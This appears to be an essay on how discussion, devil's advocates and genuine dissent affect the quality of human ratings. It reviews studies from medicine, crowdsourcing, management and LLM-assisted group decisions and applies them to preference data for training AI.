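Even if nobody follows the first speaker, a discussion can produce agreement that means little. Hofer and colleagues showed this in 2000 with 13 doctors who assessed the hospital records of 95 patients with serious complications. The doctors rated each record alone, discussed their differences in pairs, and rated it again. Because different pairs assessed the same records, the researchers could compare agreement between partners with agreement between doctors from different pairs. They measured agreement with a reliability score on which 1 is perfect.

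| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? Same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Did medical care cause the problem? Different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care? Same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| How good was the care? Different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made partners agree much more with each other but hardly more with anyone else. If partners had mainly been correcting mistakes, different pairs should have moved towards the same verdict. A developer who measured agreement only within pairs would have thought the ratings had become far more reliable.

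Before they discussed a record, partners also agreed with each other more than other doctors did. Hofer and colleagues think working together had taught them to rate alike. So scoring first doesn't keep raters fully independent if the same people discuss one item after another. Changing the groups regularly should help. Having two separate groups discuss some of the same items would also help, because the two groups should agree with each other more afterwards if discussion improves the ratings.

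Stelmakh and colleagues cite similar results from studies of grant applications, in which discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Experts may also have little disagreement to resolve. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, an analysis of European research grants, reports that experts' separate scores were already close to each other and to the score they agreed on after meeting.

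### Arguing over labels

The results are better when a question has a correct answer and people argue about it directly. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules were tricky. For example, a national official counts as living in the country they serve, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. Workers first had to pass a training quiz, which also taught them what a good argument looks like.

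The workers answered every question alone before any discussion. The software then paired people who disagreed, and they argued in a private chat until they agreed or gave up. They could change their answers and then argue with someone else. Workers in a comparison group read one written argument for the opposite answer and then decided whether to change theirs.

Chatting raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for reading an argument. But a discussion took 225 seconds of worker time on average, partly because people had to wait for replies, while reading and reconsidering took 14 seconds. Workers earned 50 cents for a discussion and 5 cents for reconsidering.

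In a second experiment, 12 workers solved puzzles in which they chose, from seven to ten options, the word that was related to one set of clues but not to another. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% afterwards. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. The puzzles were also well suited to argument, because experts had checked that each had one best answer and workers earned a bonus for ending a discussion on that answer.

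Chen, Bragg and colleagues read the chats to find out why people changed their minds. In the first experiment, the reason was a partner's argument in 79% of cases and learning the rules in 18%. Some workers also repeated arguments from earlier chats, which can spread a good point through the whole group but could also spread a bad one. Twelve matching answers are therefore much weaker evidence after discussion than before it.

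Whether discussion is worth the money depends on how often it ends with the right answer. If two blind raters are each right 70% of the time, having a third, equally accurate rater settle their disagreements gives 78.4% accuracy, the same as a majority vote of three. If discussion settled 80% of the disagreements correctly, accuracy would be 82.6%. Discussion is more accurate than asking a third rater only if it settles more than 70% of disagreements correctly. Neither method helps when both raters make the same mistake.

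Adding a third rater helps less on questions that mislead most people. Chen, Bragg and colleagues note that on questions like those in their first experiment, methods that only combine separate answers level off at about 65% accuracy, however many people answer. Discussion gives the few who understand the question a chance to explain it. But they recommend discussion only for the hardest or most important items, such as those in a difficult test set. For ordinary training data, it may be better to spend the money on more labels and accept some mistakes.

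### Turning discussion into better instructions

Raters can also discuss a few difficult items and use what they learn to improve the instructions for everyone. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried this with people who rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. Each person marked the range of scores they would accept instead of giving a single score. A wide range meant the person found the item ambiguous, while narrow ranges in different places meant people disagreed.

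Small groups discussed the items and wrote new guidelines to settle their differences. New raters then used these guidelines to judge all 50 items. Among the 10% of items that had caused the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect.

The researchers picked only five of the 50 items in each task, all with high disagreement the first time, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat with new raters anyway. But they also tried showing raters more context, such as the comment someone was replying to. That didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the same items, which suggests that the guidelines did have some effect. Context was better at reducing ambiguity, which fell by 21.4% on the most ambiguous word pairs and 25.7% on the most ambiguous comments. Developers should therefore find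 out why raters are unsure before asking them to discuss the items.

Raters can agree more without rating better. One group decided that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar, which is a convention raters can learn. Another wrote that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. That is a judgement about what people should be allowed to say, and a few crowd workers made it for everyone who rated comments after them.

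### When to talk and which scores to keep

Discussion is most useful when one rater has noticed something that the others missed. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, a review of research on pandemic policies, gives a possible example. Three reviewers judged the strength of each study separately and often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.16. They then discussed the studies and agreed on a rating for each. In 21 of 27 cases, the agreed rating matched the lowest of the three original ratings, and in the other six it was one point higher.

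According to the review, this suggests that discussion uncovered problems some reviewers had missed. That makes sense, because one serious flaw can ruin a study even if only one person sees it. But there were no correct ratings to compare with, so the critics may simply have argued harder.

Discussion can also show that raters understand the instructions differently. If one rater thinks "helpful" includes a friendly tone and another thinks it covers only the information, they could disagree on hundreds of answers without either being careless. The developer should then clarify the instructions and have new raters judge the affected items, so that the final scores don't depend on who won the argument.

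Raters sometimes disagree without either side being wrong. Suppose a user asks whether to end a friendship and raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. If 60% prefer the blunt answer, its score in the Bradley–Terry model is 0.41 higher than the gentle answer's. If discussion then persuades some of the others and the figure rises to 90%, the gap grows to 2.20. A reward model trained on the second set of ratings would be trained to score blunt advice as if almost everyone preferred it, although four in ten raters preferred the gentle answer when they judged alone.

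To tell these cases apart, developers can ask raters who change a score whether they learned a fact, understood a rule differently or came to share someone's opinion. If the rater had missed a fact that the developer can check, the new score is usually better. On matters of taste, the first score better reflects what the rater prefers without pressure from others. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so developers should also include some items with known answers and check whether the second scores are more accurate.

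Keeping the first scores makes that check possible and, as in a two-person review, preserves each rater's separate judgment. If five raters talk until they agree, their second scores may provide little more information than one rater's score.

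## Devil's advocates and genuine dissent

Recording separate scores protects disagreement, but sometimes nearly all the raters agree from the start, and they may be wrong. An old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the view the group favours. Experiments suggest that groups decide better with a devil's advocate than with no organised criticism, but that someone who really disagrees helps more. Most of these experiments used business cases or mock hiring decisions. No published study appears to have tested devil's advocates in preference collection for AI training.

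### What an assigned critic is for

The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to bring out everything negative about a candidate for sainthood, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In a modern group, the critic's most basic job is to break unanimity. Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger, even one who is wrong, frees others to speak.

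Assigning a devil's advocate should make disagreement less awkward, because everyone knows that the critic is doing a job. It also gives one person a reason to look for evidence that the others have neglected, such as a mistake that only one rater noticed.

A devil's advocate only attacks the favoured option, while a critic using dialectical inquiry also argues for a rival option. If a committee wants to hire candidate A, for example, both critics would list A's faults, but the second would also make the case for candidate B. The two methods are more similar in a preference comparison, where anything that counts against answer A helps answer B. They still differ, because a critic who attacks only A may not mention that B has the same fault.

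### Better than no critic

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which a group simply discusses a case until its members agree. Groups that used either method made better recommendations, but their members were less satisfied. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers and found that both methods again led to better decisions than consensus. Both also made people re-examine their assumptions more, but left them less willing to accept their group's decision. With practice, groups decided faster and better under all three approaches.

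According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk found in a 1990 meta-analysis that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. A common comparison in this research was the "expert approach", in which people receive an expert's recommendation without any organised challenge to it. That is a fairly weak test, since almost any second look at the recommendation might help.

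It's less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. The 1989 experiment found no difference between them, but Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose better ones than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Managers led the process in the organisations but not in the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. Case studies also rarely show what would have happened without the method.

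A devil's advocate can also help when each member of a group knows something the others don't. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions in this situation than groups that discussed freely. The groups with an advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

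### Weaker than someone who means it

Nemeth doubted that acting a part could replace real disagreement, and tested this in two experiments published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Unknown to the participants, the computer supplied all the messages they received. In these messages, two people agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. B's arguments for a high award were the same whether they were presented as sincere or assigned.

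Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. The role may therefore have strengthened the view it was meant to test, perhaps because people who have answered a few objections feel they have considered the other side enough.

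In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the role more convincing. An accomplice typed the same scripted arguments in every group over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. In one version, the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others, the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the script, or known to match it.

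Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the arguments did no better than the other two versions. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

The "sincere" dissenters in these experiments followed a script, just as the devil's advocates did. The experiments therefore show the effect of *believing* that someone really disagrees, with the arguments held constant. A real dissenter may also know more or argue better than a devil's advocate. However, neither experiment tested whether people reached a correct answer. More balanced thoughts and more solutions probably help a company choose a strategy, but they may not help a rater decide which of two answers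 contains an error.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately favoured the same option, while in others one member had favoured a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced confirmation bias in the groups' search for information more than the devil's advocate did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identify the groups' level of confidence as an important part of the explanation.

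### When the dissenter is right, and when nobody is

In a later experiment that measured correct decisions, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006). The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only part of this information: three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad points for each of the others. This created a hidden profile, and most students initially preferred the wrong candidate.

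| Members' private choices before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Any, with full information for everyone | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seemed to help even when every member was wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed. One of the groups that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. The result was the same whether one person disagreed with two others or all three disagreed.

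The evidence that dissenters help even when they are wrong is fairly weak, however. The difference between 7% and 26% has a p-value of 0.044, and a standard correction for small samples would raise it to about 0.09. A 1985 experiment found no benefit from disagreement, with 12% of divided groups and 24% of united groups choosing the best option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note, though, that its method of creating disagreement worked poorly.

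The benefit of having a member who is right is much clearer. But the experimenters couldn't assign that member entirely at random, because they needed someone who had already chosen the best candidate, and such people may have been better judges or more persuasive. None of the groups had an assigned devil's advocate, so the experiment also can't show how much of the benefit a good critic could have provided.

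### Why both sets of results can be true

The favourable studies mostly compare a devil's advocate with consensus, free discussion or an unchallenged expert, while the unfavourable ones compare it with someone who disagrees or appears to. Using a devil's advocate could easily be better than having no dissent but worse than having a genuine dissenter.

This doesn't explain everything, because the role had no measurable benefit in Nemeth's second experiment. The way groups used the criticism may account for the rest. In the business experiments, the criticism was part of an organised procedure for examining a plan, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this structure may have improved the decisions. In Nemeth's experiments, participants only read scripted messages, which couldn't be adapted to what they wrote.

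A group may also benefit from having both genuine dissent and a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups had a weaker tendency to keep putting money into a failing choice when their members had disagreed beforehand and one member was also given the role of devil's advocate.

### Language models as critics

When a language model plays devil's advocate, nobody in the group has to risk their colleagues' disapproval by taking the role. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, most with three members. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a private prediction and then saw one from a simple AI model. The group discussed the case by chat, everyone could revise their prediction,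 and the majority decided.

In most groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in the discussion. It argued against either the AI model's prediction or the prediction most members had made privately. It either posted three objections at the start or replied to people throughout. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the AI model's prediction and replied throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate.

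Even that result is weak evidence, because its p-value was 0.047 and the researchers tested four versions. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on the AI when it was wrong. The AI was right on only about 56% of the cases in the pool, so objections to it were justified almost half the time. A critic would have a harder job with labels that are usually right.

The devil's advocate that argued against the group's own majority, the version most like a critic on a panel of raters, had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments may not have been convincing enough, or that its criticism may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. The model also repeated itself, and one participant proposed to "Let the devil dance by its own". Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably find better objections, but they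 could also make bad objections more convincing.

The most accurate groups in the experiment rated their own performance lowest, so raters' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a critic is helping.

More recent trials have tested whether an AI critic makes it easier for a junior member to disagree. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, formed 12 groups, each with three seniors who could influence the pay of one junior. The seniors and the junior received instructions that led them to favour different options. GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. People were more satisfied with the decision when GPT-4o took part (5.89 out of 7, compared with 5.31 without it), but they didn't feel significantly safer about speaking up.

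*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) expanded this to 24 groups. In half of them, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. This was meant to protect juniors, but they rated their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7 on average with this system, compared with 4.25 without any AI. They also felt less influential. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it".

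The two reports shouldn't count as separate confirmations that an AI critic raises satisfaction. The juniors' safety ratings with the critic have the same average and standard deviation in both, so the 12 groups in the first report are probably among the 24 in the second. Each AI condition also had only 12 juniors, and the tasks had no correct answer. The results concern how people felt, and the groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

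The seniors' comments nevertheless fit Nemeth's results. People were influenced more by scripted arguments when they thought a colleague believed them, and seemed to give a colleague's real arguments less weight when they thought the arguments came from a machine. A developer who has found a human dissenter shouldn't pass that person's reasons through an AI that presents them as its own.

### A critic on a rating panel

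Suppose a user asks for a short program that finds the median of a list of numbers. Answer A explains each step, while answer B is just the program. Five raters judge the pair privately. Three choose A because it's easier to follow, and two choose B because it's shorter. The software locks these votes, as in delayed discussion.

A critic from outside the panel, either a person or a language model, joins only at this point, with the task of arguing against A. The critic runs A's program on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and reports that it gives 3, although the median is 2.5. The raters check this in a few seconds and vote again in private, and all five choose B. Discussion alone might not have found the mistake, because the two raters who chose B hadn't noticed it either.

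Now suppose that A's program works. A critic who has to object to something might complain that the explanation is padded, and this could persuade two raters to switch to a worse answer. Let p be the chance that the panel's first majority is right. If the critic overturns a wrong majority with probability s and a right one with probability h, then

accuracy after the criticism = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)s

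The critic improves accuracy only if s/h is greater than p/(1 − p). The table applies this condition to five raters who are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors.

| First vote | Share of pairs | Chance that the majority is right | How many times more often the critic must overturn wrong majorities than right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% | 12.7 |
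| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 69 |

On these figures, a critic should review only close votes. But when raters share errors, a unanimous vote is less reliable than the last row suggests. Kohli's AI judges were wrong on 9% of the questions they all agreed on, and at that rate the critic would need a ratio of about 10. A developer could send a small random sample of unanimous pairs to a critic to estimate how often the raters were all wrong.

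The critic should be free to report that there is no serious fault, so that objections aren't forced. The developer can also require evidence that raters can check, such as a test case or a source, which would allow an objection like "A gives the wrong result for four numbers" but rule out "A feels padded".

The criticism can also become an anchor, much like a machine's suggested label. All five raters read the same objection, so their second votes are no longer independent. If one language model criticises every pair and often objects that short answers leave things out, its criticism will bias the whole dataset towards long answers. If raters know that the critic always argues against the most popular answer, they can infer from an objection to A that most of their colleagues chose A.

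Presenting a case for each answer, in random order, would hide the vote and make the pressure on raters less one-sided. This resembles dialectical inquiry and the earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers didn't significantly raise overall accuracy.

The other problem is that criticism takes time. Suppose that a blind judgement takes three minutes, and that writing the criticism, reading it and voting again takes 15 minutes of people's time per pair. If the critic reviews only the 3–2 votes and overturns 40% of the wrong majorities and 5% of the right ones, accuracy across all pairs rises from 83.7% to 87.4%. Four more blind raters on the same pairs would take 12 minutes per pair and raise accuracy to 89.7%. A language model could save people the time of writing the criticism, but the raters would still have to read and check it.

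If raters' errors are independent, it is better to hire more raters than to pay for a critic. A critic is worth paying for when the developer suspects a mistake that most raters would miss, as in the median program, because most extra raters would miss it too.

### Choosing raters who already disagree

A developer may not need to invent dissent, because preference data already contain plenty of it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. The raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers excluded those that everyone judged to be tied or only slightly different.

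Direct opposition can be much rarer. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with raters hired from the public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called the answers equally good and the other preferred one. Four raters also have more chances to disagree than two groups that each give one verdict.

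After the private votes, software could form a panel with people from each side and ask them to explain their choices. Panelists would then give arguments they actually believe, and nobody would have to object to a label they think is right. In the pilot experiment, one dissenter among three people was as useful as three different opinions, so a panel may not need an even split.

Such a panel is good for finding mistakes but not for measuring what people prefer. If 90% of raters favour a blunt answer and the panel has two people from each side, its vote is weak evidence of what raters in general prefer. The developer should still use the original votes to estimate how popular each answer is. If the disagreement reflects an ambiguous question or different values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes it can, there may be no mistake for the panel to find.

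Some disagreement also comes from raters who have no settled view and so can't supply genuine dissent. The repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would help identify these raters.

Developers can also lose dissenters without meaning to. One choice they face, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, is whether to remove people who give too many unexpected responses. Removing them may get rid of careless raters, but it also removes anyone who regularly notices what the others miss. Testing these raters on items with known answers would be fairer than comparing them with the majority.

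The method fails when all the raters make the same mistake, because none of them holds the opposing view. The developer could then bring in people with different knowledge, such as programmers for the median question. Nemeth told Schlitz that a mix of demographic groups doesn't guarantee a mix of perspectives, so past votes or relevant skills may be better criteria than age or nationality.

For a few important items, a rater who agrees with the majority could write a serious case against the majority's view. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where someone spends several days writing a case against a planned purchase and then answers questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter, though this is a judgement about one firm's practice, not an experimental result. Several days would be too long for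 one preference comparison, but an hour might be reasonable for an item in a test set that a developer will use for years.
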